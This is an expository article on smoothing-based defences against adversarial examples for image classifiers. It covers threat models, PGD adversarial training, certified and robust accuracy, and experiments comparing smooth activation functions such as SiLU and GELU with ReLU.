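# Smoothing methods for adversarial robustness: smooth activations, losses and classifiers, and the limits of their guarantees

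## Adversarial examples and what can be smoothed

Smoothing methods are defences that protect machine-learning classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In the best-known case, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

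Smoothing defences make some part of a classifier respond more gradually to changes in its input. They can smooth the activation function in each neuron, the loss that an attacker tries to increase, or the final decision. Smoothing the activation function or the loss raises the model's measured accuracy under attack. Smoothing the decision can also yield a proof that no input change below a certain size will alter the answer.

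Papers differ on one detail of the definition. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, count any change of label as a successful attack, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the new label to be wrong. The two definitions differ on images that the model already misclassified before the attack.

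### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what the defender assumes about the attacker, including a number for how large a "slight" change can be. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or a particular one. Knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the outputs, to white-box access, where the attacker has the architecture and every parameter. Defence research mostly assumes white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. Even then, the defender may keep secret the random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction.

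An attacker's capability is usually given as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a chosen norm. If an attacker raises one pixel of a two-pixel image by 3 grey levels and lowers the other by 4, the ℓ1 norm of the change is the sum of the two sizes, 7. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that, with two pixels, the region open to the attacker is a diamond under ℓ1, a circle under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

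The units of ε often cause confusion. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so "ε = 4" under ℓ∞ means that every value may change by up to 4 grey levels. Many papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 4/255, or about 0.016. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both conventions, with ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, and ε = 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The MNIST budget is much larger, at about 76 grey levels.

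Norm bounds only crudely approximate what real attackers do. A malware author needs a file that still works as malware and has no reason to keep the change small. Even for images, a budget can be too large to make sense. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image uniformly grey. Carlini and colleagues still defend norms, because a precise threat model makes a robustness claim falsifiable, and because a model that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too. However, results for one threat model do not carry over to another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, gives the same warning about attack success rates in its field.

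### Why small changes add up

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose a model computes one score as a weighted sum of these inputs, every weight has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and inputs run from 0 to 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 raises each input that has a positive weight by that amount and lowers each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.0003, but together they raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

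If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. This is about 55 times smaller than the aligned shift, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. Quadrupling the number of inputs, with weights of the same size, quadruples the aligned shift but only doubles the random one.

This is the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples in general: networks behave almost linearly near an ordinary input, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. They also tested what the arithmetic implies about noise. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on images with random changes of ±ε left the error at 86.2%, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. It remains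 open whether near-linearity fully explains adversarial examples. Anderson and colleagues list rival accounts, including that networks memorise their training data or rely on surface statistics of the images.

### Adversarial training and one step of PGD

Training on attacks made against the current model is called adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

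$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For an image x with true label y, the attacker picks the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss L (the penalty for a poor prediction). The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the trainer picks the parameters θ that minimize this average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under an ℓ∞ budget one step is

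$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, puts any value that has left the permitted range back at its edge. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps from a random starting point. Consider a pixel value that was 100 in the original image, so that it may range from 92 to 108, and suppose it now stands at 107. The attack computes the gradient, which gives for every input the direction in which the loss rises. If the loss rises with this pixel, the step adds 2 and makes 109; the projection returns it to 108. All 3,072 values move at once in this way. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, a steep slope and a faint one move a pixel equally far, and a slope of exactly zero does not move it at all.

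After seven such steps, the network trains on the altered image with its true label. Each update therefore takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

This procedure departs from the formula in two ways. First, PGD may miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is encouraging, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. Second, the outer step follows the gradient at the worst-case input. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this but assumes that the loss has continuous derivatives, and the usual activation function, ReLU, breaks that assumption. Training worked anyway, so the case for smooth activations depends on how much they improve it in experiments.

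### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial training commonly lowers it. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, and it depends heavily on the attack. The same adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes in its comparison of robustness measures that a failed attack shows only that none has been found yet. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the true figure, and a stronger attack can lower it. Random testing can easily miss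 rare faults that an attacker would deliberately look for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

Gradient masking occurs when a model appears robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient from queries or by attacking a different loss.

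Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction. When a proof fails, Li and colleagues explain, either the input is vulnerable or the proof method is too loose, so certified accuracy can underestimate robustness. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so its running time can grow exponentially with network size, and practical methods replace the exact worst case with a conservative bound.

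Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, report all three measures for one CIFAR-10 network. The network's clean accuracy is 81.1%. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
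| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

The true figure lies between the two middle columns. At the largest budget, more than a fifth of the test images have been neither successfully attacked nor proved robust. These budgets are also much smaller than they look next to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because an ℓ2 perturbation of length 108/255, spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, changes each input by less than two grey levels.

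Terms vary between papers, so it helps to check definitions when comparing them. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, while *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) uses it in the ordinary sense of accuracy under a fixed set of attacks.

### Smoothness, slope and curvature

Everyday speech would call any gentle function smooth. The technical literature separates three properties, and a function can have one without the others.

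*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) defines a function as smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere. ReLU, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, is not smooth because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin. Parametric softplus, (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx)), is a smooth substitute. Here α sets how sharply the curve bends. With α = 10, the slope is 0.27 at x = −0.1, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 0.1, so it passes through the values between 0 and 1 that ReLU's slope skips.

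The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of points. It is 3 for the function 3x and 1 for ReLU, even though ReLU has a kink. The function x² is smooth but has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper. With many inputs, the constant depends on the norm. The linear score above has a constant of 0.55 under ℓ2 and 30.72 under ℓ∞, and multiplying 30.72 by 8/255 gives the same shift of 0.96 as before.

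A known Lipschitz constant gives a robustness guarantee with little extra computation. If a network's vector of class scores has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin M, then no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below M/(√2·L) can change the prediction. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. Lai and colleagues apply this rule by building networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, because it cannot exceed the product of the layers' constants.

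Curvature is the largest absolute value of the second derivative, or the fastest the slope can change. For x² it is 2. For parametric softplus it is α/4, which gives 2.5 at α = 10 and 25 at α = 100, while the Lipschitz constant stays at 1. As α grows, the curve approaches ReLU and remains smooth, but it bends more sharply.

The linear score has a constant derivative and zero curvature, so it is as smooth as a function can be, but an attacker can still shift it by 0.96 with invisible changes to the input. Smoothness therefore protects a model only if it improves training or comes with a limit on slope.

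### What a defender can smooth

The smallest change is to smooth the activation function, which a network applies after each weighted sum. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function improves the gradients used to generate adversarial training examples and to update the network. Xie and colleagues measured higher robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. A smooth activation does not by itself certify robustness, but it can be a condition of a proof that does. The survey by Li and colleagues includes a curvature-based certificate that requires an activation with a nonzero second derivative, which rules out ReLU. At the time of the survey, this method had scaled to networks of the size used for CIFAR-10.

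A defender can also smooth the loss surface, meaning the loss as a function of the input or, in some methods, of the network's parameters. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists gradient penalties among the standard options, and adding noise during training is another. If the loss is nearly flat around an image, a small change to the image gains the attacker little. But training flattens the surface around the training images and does not bound the loss around new ones. The defender again gets a better measured score, which needs careful testing because a surface that is flat at the image but steep a little way off can deprive an attack of useful gradients while adversarial examples remain nearby.

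Randomized smoothing instead smooths the classifier's decision. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. A small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change the vote shares only slightly, whatever the base classifier does. If the winning class has a large enough lead, no small shift can change the answer. The lead and the noise level σ determine the certified radius, which is the size of shift up to which this guarantee holds.

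The proof behind randomized smoothing doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to very large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) contrasts the method with exact and convex-optimisation methods, which it describes as needing too much computation to scale. This advantage has since narrowed, as Lai and colleagues now certify Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, the large standard photograph benchmark, with a single pass per image. Randomized smoothing needs many passes for each prediction, and its proof holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The certificate covers only the majority vote, not the base classifier run once on a clean image.

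## Training with smooth activation functions: the experiments of Xie and colleagues

Before 2020, researchers commonly assumed that, apart from size, a network's architecture had little effect on its robustness. Xie and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function and leaving adversarial training unchanged, a combination they called smooth adversarial training. On ImageNet, a standard network's robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and its clean accuracy also rose slightly.

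Xie and colleagues hypothesize that smooth activations help because ReLU's slope jumps at zero, which degrades the gradients that adversarial training depends on.

### How a kink can spoil a gradient

Each step of adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to craft an adversarial example and then to update the network's weights. Both computations work backwards through the network, multiplying the gradient at every neuron by the slope of the activation function at that neuron's input. ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so each neuron either blocks the gradient or passes it on unchanged.

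If a ReLU neuron's input is −0.05, a slight change to the image might raise it to 0.05, which would switch the neuron on and perhaps change the network's answer. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this, because ReLU's slope at −0.05 is 0. Conversely, if the input is 0.05, the slope is 1, even though a slight change to the image could switch the neuron off. These inaccuracies should most affect attacks that take a single large step, because they use the gradient at the starting image for the whole distance.

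Xie and colleagues' first substitute for ReLU was Parametric Softplus, whose slope is

$$f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the neuron at −0.05 now has a slope of 0.38 and the one at 0.05 has a slope of 0.62, so both contribute to the gradient. Farther from zero, the function is almost identical to ReLU, with a slope of 0.007 at −0.5 and 0.993 at 0.5.

### Changing only the gradients

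Replacing ReLU changes both the gradients used in training and the function the trained network computes. Xie and colleagues separated these effects by keeping ReLU in the forward pass, which produces the network's output, and using the slope of Parametric Softplus only in the backward pass, which produces the gradients.

They ran the experiment with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters. To limit computation, they generated each adversarial training example with a single PGD step and a budget of ε = 4 grey levels under ℓ∞. Each update then needs about two gradient computations, whereas training with seven PGD steps needs eight. They tested the trained networks against 200 steps of PGD with the same budget.

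| Where the softplus slope replaced ReLU's | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.0% | – |
| In the attack | 34.5% | 1.5 points |
| In the weight updates | 35.8% | 2.8 points |
| In both | 36.9% | 3.9 points |

This comparison is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis. All four networks are ordinary ReLU networks after training, so their differences must come from the gradients used during training. The sum of the two individual gains (1.5 + 2.8 = 4.3) is also close to the combined gain, as expected if the kink harms the attack and the weight updates in largely separate ways.

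The substituted gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one the network computes, but it still trained a better network than the exact gradient did. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the continuous slope caused the improvement. Parametric Softplus with α = 1,000 would be just as smooth by definition, but its gradients would be almost the same as ReLU's. With α = 10, the slope changes gradually over a wide range of inputs, which may matter more than the absence of a jump. The next section examines this alternative explanation.

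### Replacing ReLU in both passes

Using Parametric Softplus in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy from 36.9% to 38.7%. Other smooth functions did better, and the best was SiLU, which multiplies its input x by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its graph looks like a softened ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

| Activation function | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.1 | Robust accuracy |
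|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 | 33.0% |
| Parametric Softplus (α = 10) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 38.7% |
| ELU | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 41.1% |
| SiLU | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 42.3% |

The SiLU network also reached a clean accuracy of 69.7%, 0.9 points above the ReLU network. Xie and colleagues therefore described the extra robustness as free, because it came with no loss of accuracy and no additional computation. Both networks, however, had been adversarially trained. Ordinary training takes ResNet-50 to about 76.9% on clean images, so smooth adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy by about seven points.

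The better gradients explain only part of the improvement. Parametric Softplus gained 5.7 points over ReLU, of which 3.9 came from the backward pass alone. SiLU gained another 3.6 points over Parametric Softplus although both are smooth, so some other property must account for that difference.

### Ruling out other causes

Smooth activations differ from ReLU in more than smoothness. SiLU and ELU, for example, give nonzero outputs for negative inputs, where ReLU gives exactly zero. To check whether this was the real cause, Xie and colleagues designed a function called SmoothReLU that is zero for every negative input:

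$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(\alpha x+1) & x\ge 0\\[2pt] 0 & x<0\end{cases}\qquad f'(x)=\begin{cases}\frac{\alpha x}{1+\alpha x} & x\ge 0\\[2pt] 0 & x<0\end{cases}$$

SmoothReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs, and its slope rises continuously from 0 at the origin towards 1 as the input grows. Training adjusts its parameter α along with the weights, and as α grows the function approaches ReLU. SmoothReLU reached a robust accuracy of 40.3%, 7.3 points more than ReLU, so an activation function can give a large gain without responding to negative inputs.

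They also ran the test in the other direction, by putting a kink into a smooth function. ELU returns x for positive inputs and a(e^x − 1) for negative ones, where a is a constant. Just above zero its slope is 1, and just below zero it is a. The two match only when a = 1, and at a = 2 the slope jumps from 2 to 1 at the origin. Robust accuracy fell steadily as a increased, from 41.1% at a = 1 to 33.2% at a = 2, which is about where ReLU stands. (The text of the paper once gives the first figure as 41.4%, but its table has 41.1%, and the differences stated in the text fit the table.)

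CELU, a close relative of ELU, serves as the control. For negative inputs it uses a(e^(x/a) − 1), so its slope there is e^(x/a), which reaches 1 at the origin for any a. Over the same range of a, CELU stayed within 0.5 points of its best result, whereas ELU fell by 7.9 points.

ELU and CELU make a good comparison because at a = 2 both level off at −2 for very negative inputs. But besides the kink, they also differ in steepness. ELU's slope reaches 2 just below zero, so a neuron can double a change in its input, while CELU's slope never exceeds 1. This extra steepness could explain some of ELU's worse performance.

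In two further controls, Xie and colleagues tested whether ordinary improvements to training could make up for the robustness lost by using ReLU. Giving the training attack more steps made the ReLU network slightly more robust, but it required more computation and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Doubling the length of training raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Neither change came close to the 9.3-point gain in robust accuracy from SiLU.

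### Larger networks and the exception of CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues next made the networks deeper and wider and gave them larger images. They ended with EfficientNet-L1, from a family of convolutional networks that increases depth, width and image size together. It reached a clean accuracy of 82.2% and a robust accuracy of 58.6%, compared with 72.7% and 47.0% for the previous best defence, which trained the network to have a nearly linear loss around each image. The result shows that the method still works at that size, but the 11.6-point gain in robust accuracy can't be attributed to the activation function alone, since the new network was also much larger.

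On the small images of CIFAR-10, SiLU and ELU lowered robustness compared with ReLU, although they had been the two strongest functions in the ImageNet table. Their smoothness doesn't depend on the dataset, so smoothness alone can't predict which activation will help.

Xie and colleagues later retitled the paper *Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale* (2023) and rewrote its abstract. The new version reports the same headline figures but frames the work as a study of activation functions on ImageNet, and its abstract no longer uses the name "smooth adversarial training". This narrower framing fits the evidence better, given the results on CIFAR-10.

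### Do the gains hold elsewhere?

One of the first follow-ups, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), used the activation function to settle a dispute over whether vision Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Vision Transformers divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Several researchers had reported that these models were more robust, but Bai's team, which included Xie, objected that the comparisons had matched large Transformers against small convolutional networks and had trained them differently. The team compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Transformer of similar size (22 million parameters) and similar clean accuracy.

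After adversarial training with single-step PGD and ε = 4, the Transformer did better than ResNet-50. The team then tried to transfer parts of the Transformer's training recipe to ResNet-50. Training collapsed with the Transformer's optimizer, AdamW, and became unstable with its strong data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images. The Transformer's activation function, GELU, did transfer successfully. GELU is a smooth function close in shape to SiLU.

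| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 34.2% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

With GELU, the convolutional network matched the Transformer. The comparison did not include a DeiT-S with ReLU, so it is unclear whether ReLU's kink hurts a Transformer as much as it hurts a convolutional network.

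These figures are also evidence against gradient masking. GELU's advantage grows from 6.8 points against ten steps of PGD to 8.0 against a hundred steps and 9.1 against AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. If gradient masking explained the advantage, it should have shrunk as the attacks grew stronger.

This parity holds only for deliberate attacks. Bai and colleagues found that the Transformer still did better on unusual inputs not designed to fool a network, such as fogged or stylized photographs, and they credited its mechanism for relating patches. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) later traced robustness benefits to other features of the Transformer's design.

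Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), a separate team at Georgia Tech and Intel, found a smaller gain. In *Robust Principles*, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Fast-AT, a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, and tested it against ten steps of PGD at ε = 4. Robust accuracy was 30.6% with ReLU. GELU raised it by 2.5 points and SiLU by 3.5 points. The SiLU gain was about a third of the one Xie and colleagues had reported.

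The shorter attack explains part of this gap, because GELU's advantage in the Transformer study was also smaller against a ten-step attack. But it was still 6.8 points there, compared with 2.5 here, so the training recipe must matter too. Peng's baseline network had a clean accuracy of only 56.1%, more than ten points below the ReLU networks in the other two studies. A defender with a short training schedule should probably expect to gain a few points rather than nine.

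The effect itself looks reliable. When Peng and colleagues added SiLU to a network that they had already improved in three other ways, robust accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.7%. They trained each version three times and tested every run three times, and the standard deviations were below 0.3 points.

Xie and colleagues also tested PReLU, which gives nonzero outputs for negative inputs, as SiLU does, but generally keeps a kink at zero. It scored 30.4%, no better than ReLU. Together with the SmoothReLU result, this makes it unlikely that the response to negative inputs is what helps.

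The evidence from CIFAR-10 remains mixed. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal gave SiLU-type functions one or two parameters that the network learns during training. With additional synthetic training images, one of these functions beat ReLU by 4.5 points on the small network ResNet-18 and by 2.7 points on a larger one. So a SiLU variant can help on CIFAR-10, at least with more data and a learned shape. On ImageNet, both of the learned versions that Peng's team tried scored below plain SiLU.

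### Adversarial training with web-scale data

Xie's group later studied scale instead of activation functions. Vision Transformers use GELU by default, so anyone who trains one normally gets a smooth activation without choosing it. It was still unclear how much robustness could improve with larger networks and more data.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation needed by splitting training into two stages. Their method, AdvXL, first trains the network for a long time on images reduced to 112 × 112 pixels, with single-step attacks, and then briefly on 224 × 224 images, with three-step attacks. In a test on ImageNet with a mid-sized Transformer, 200 epochs of the first stage alone gave a robust accuracy of 39.3% against 20-step PGD. Another 20 epochs of the second stage raised this to 52.5%. Training at the larger size throughout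 gave 54.5% but took about four times the computation.

Stronger attacks in the long first stage of training made almost no difference to robustness. Networks trained with one, two or three attack steps in that stage scored 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% at the end of training. The single-step attacks that Xie and colleagues had used to save computation therefore sacrifice little robustness, as long as a short period of stronger attacks follows.

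The savings let the team scale up in several ways. The web images had captions but no class labels, so the team trained the network to match each attacked image with its caption. The robust accuracies below were measured against PGD attacks of twenty steps.

| Transformer | Training data besides ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | none | 74.8% | 54.7% |
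| ViT-H | none | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion images) | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H added 0.2 points. With the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K, the same change added 2.2 points, so a large network needs a large dataset to benefit from its size. More varied data also helped without longer training. When ViT-L was trained on the same number of samples, but with some drawn from ImageNet-21K, its robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

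The largest network, with a billion parameters, reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4, compared with the previous record of 59.6%. Wang and colleagues report that it took about twelve times as much computation as the previous record holder. The network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it was also more robust than earlier ones to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, with robust accuracies of 70.4% and 46.7%. None of the published comparisons varied the activation function, so GELU's contribution can't be determined from them.

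Xie and colleagues then turned to models that combine images and language. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, learns to match images with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. Earlier defences briefly fine-tuned a finished CLIP on adversarial examples from ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained such a model on adversarial images from the start, again using DataComp-1B and increasing the image size and attack strength in stages. Without any training on ImageNet's own labels, their model, ΔCLIP, classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and 60.0% under attack at ε = 4. OpenAI's CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%, and the best fine-tuned version scored 42.5% under attack. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other models and learned from different data, so its lead is not due only to adversarial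 training from the start.

They then used ΔCLIP as the image encoder of LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, and continued adversarial training on the chatbot, which made it more robust. When they tried the same with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model broke down completely. This suggests that late-stage adversarial training needs to start from a robust encoder.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares AdvXL image encoders with FARE, one of the defences that fine-tune CLIP, on several tasks. Training at scale usually gave the more robust encoder, though not on every task, and the unattacked scores were lower than with ordinary CLIP. On the task where the ordinary CLIP encoder's score fell furthest, from 100.3 to 9.6 at ε = 4, the largest AdvXL encoder's score fell from 85.7 to 73.6 and FARE's from 87.6 to 55.0. On another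 task, FARE scored higher under attack, with 36.9 against 32.5.

### Training a network this way

For someone who wants to build a classifier with a smooth activation, the experiments suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix the threat model, and train a network with ReLU as a baseline. Without one, nobody can tell what the new activation contributed, since the reported gains on ImageNet range from 2.5 to more than 9 points.
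2. Replace every ReLU, in the forward and the backward pass, and keep the new function when the network goes into use. For ImageNet-sized problems SiLU is a sensible first choice. For small images, try several functions.
3. For each batch, craft adversarial examples against the current network with one PGD step, then update the weights on those examples. Both computations should use the smooth function.
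4. After every epoch, measure accuracy on held-out images against two attacks: the one used in training and PGD with at least ten steps.
5. If the budget allows, finish with a short stage of three-step attacks on full-sized images.
6. Test the finished network and the baseline against a long PGD attack and AutoAttack.

The check after every epoch is there mainly to catch catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones. Single-step training is prone to this failure. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a typical case, in which a small network was trained on CIFAR-10 against single gradient steps with ε = 8. Around epoch 13, its accuracy against the single step suddenly jumped while its accuracy against ten steps of PGD collapsed, so a check that used only the training attack would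 have missed the failure.

*Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022), another study from Xie's group, reports that accuracy against PGD can drop to zero within several epochs. Some researchers attribute this collapse to the weakness of the single-step attack, which would make a stronger attack the obvious fix. The study's experiments suggest that other changes to training can also prevent the collapse without adding attack steps.

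Training can also fail from the start. When Bai's team first trained DeiT-S on adversarial examples, it reached a robust accuracy of only about 4% against five steps of PGD, because strong augmentation and attacks together made the training images too hard to learn from. When the team instead increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, the same network reached about 44%. Removing the strong augmentation and switching to the optimizer normally used for convolutional networks also stabilized training, but robust accuracy against a hundred steps of PGD was 8.4 points lower than with the gradual increase.

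A less dramatic warning sign is a score that keeps falling as the attack gets stronger, though some decline is normal. The ReLU network in the Transformer study scored 38.7% against five steps of PGD and 26.4% against AutoAttack, so a short attack can overstate robustness by twelve points even when training has gone well. The comparison with the baseline should therefore use the strongest attack available. If the smooth network's lead disappears under that attack, as it may on CIFAR-10 with SiLU, the defender should try a different activation function before devoting more resources to training.

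## Choosing an activation function: smoothness or low curvature

Since SiLU helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, a continuous slope can't be the whole explanation. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) argued that the property that matters is curvature, the maximum rate at which the slope changes. SiLU has both a continuous slope and low curvature, so comparing it with ReLU doesn't show which one matters. Singla and colleagues also tested a smooth function with high curvature and a kinked function whose slope changes only a little.

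The curvature of the common smooth functions is easy to compute because their second derivatives peak at zero. Parametric Softplus has a curvature of α/4, which is 0.25 for plain Softplus (α = 1). SiLU is x·s(x), where s is the sigmoid, and the second derivative of a function of this form at zero is 2s′(0). The sigmoid's slope at zero is 1/4, so SiLU has a curvature of 0.5. The same rule gives 0.80 for GELU. Researchers often treat ReLU's curvature as infinite because Parametric Softplus approaches ReLU as α grows.

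### Curvature and the smallest successful attack

Singla and colleagues motivate their hypothesis with a two-layer network that has a single output, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x). Here W₁ and w₂ hold the weights, σ is the activation function, and the sign of f decides the class. The input Hessian, which is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the input, describes how sharply the output bends as the image changes:

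$$\nabla_x^2 f(x)=W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

Here ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication of two vectors, and diag places the resulting vector on the diagonal of a matrix. Each neuron's contribution to the Hessian is proportional to σ″ at its input, so for fixed weights, an activation function with low curvature keeps the Hessian small.

Suppose that f(x) = −c for some image, so that an attacker must raise the output by c to change the class. Let g be the gradient of f at x, and let ν be the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest upward bend in any direction. If the output follows its second-order approximation, the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation δ* obeys a bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2019:

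$$\|\delta^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs falls from 0.83 at ν = 0.5 to 0.46 at ν = 5. Upward curvature helps the attacker because the slope gets steeper as the perturbation grows.

Singla and colleagues offer this only as intuition. The formula can't explain why ReLU would do badly, since ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the Hessian is zero for almost every image. The weights also aren't fixed in practice. A SiLU with a sharper bend, x·sigmoid(βx), equals SiLU(βx)/β. A network with ordinary SiLU can therefore compute the same function as one with the sharper version, and have the same input Hessian, if the weights before the activation are multiplied by β and the weights after it are divided by β. So curvature must act through training,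 which starts from small weights and usually penalizes large ones.

As expected, in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on test images was higher for activation functions with more curvature.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images starts to rise soon after the first cut in the learning rate, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Rice and colleagues (2020) called this robust overfitting and found it across datasets, architectures and threat models. By contrast, large networks can usually train to convergence on ordinary images without getting worse on new ones. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse, robust overfitting develops gradually and also affects networks trained against strong attacks.

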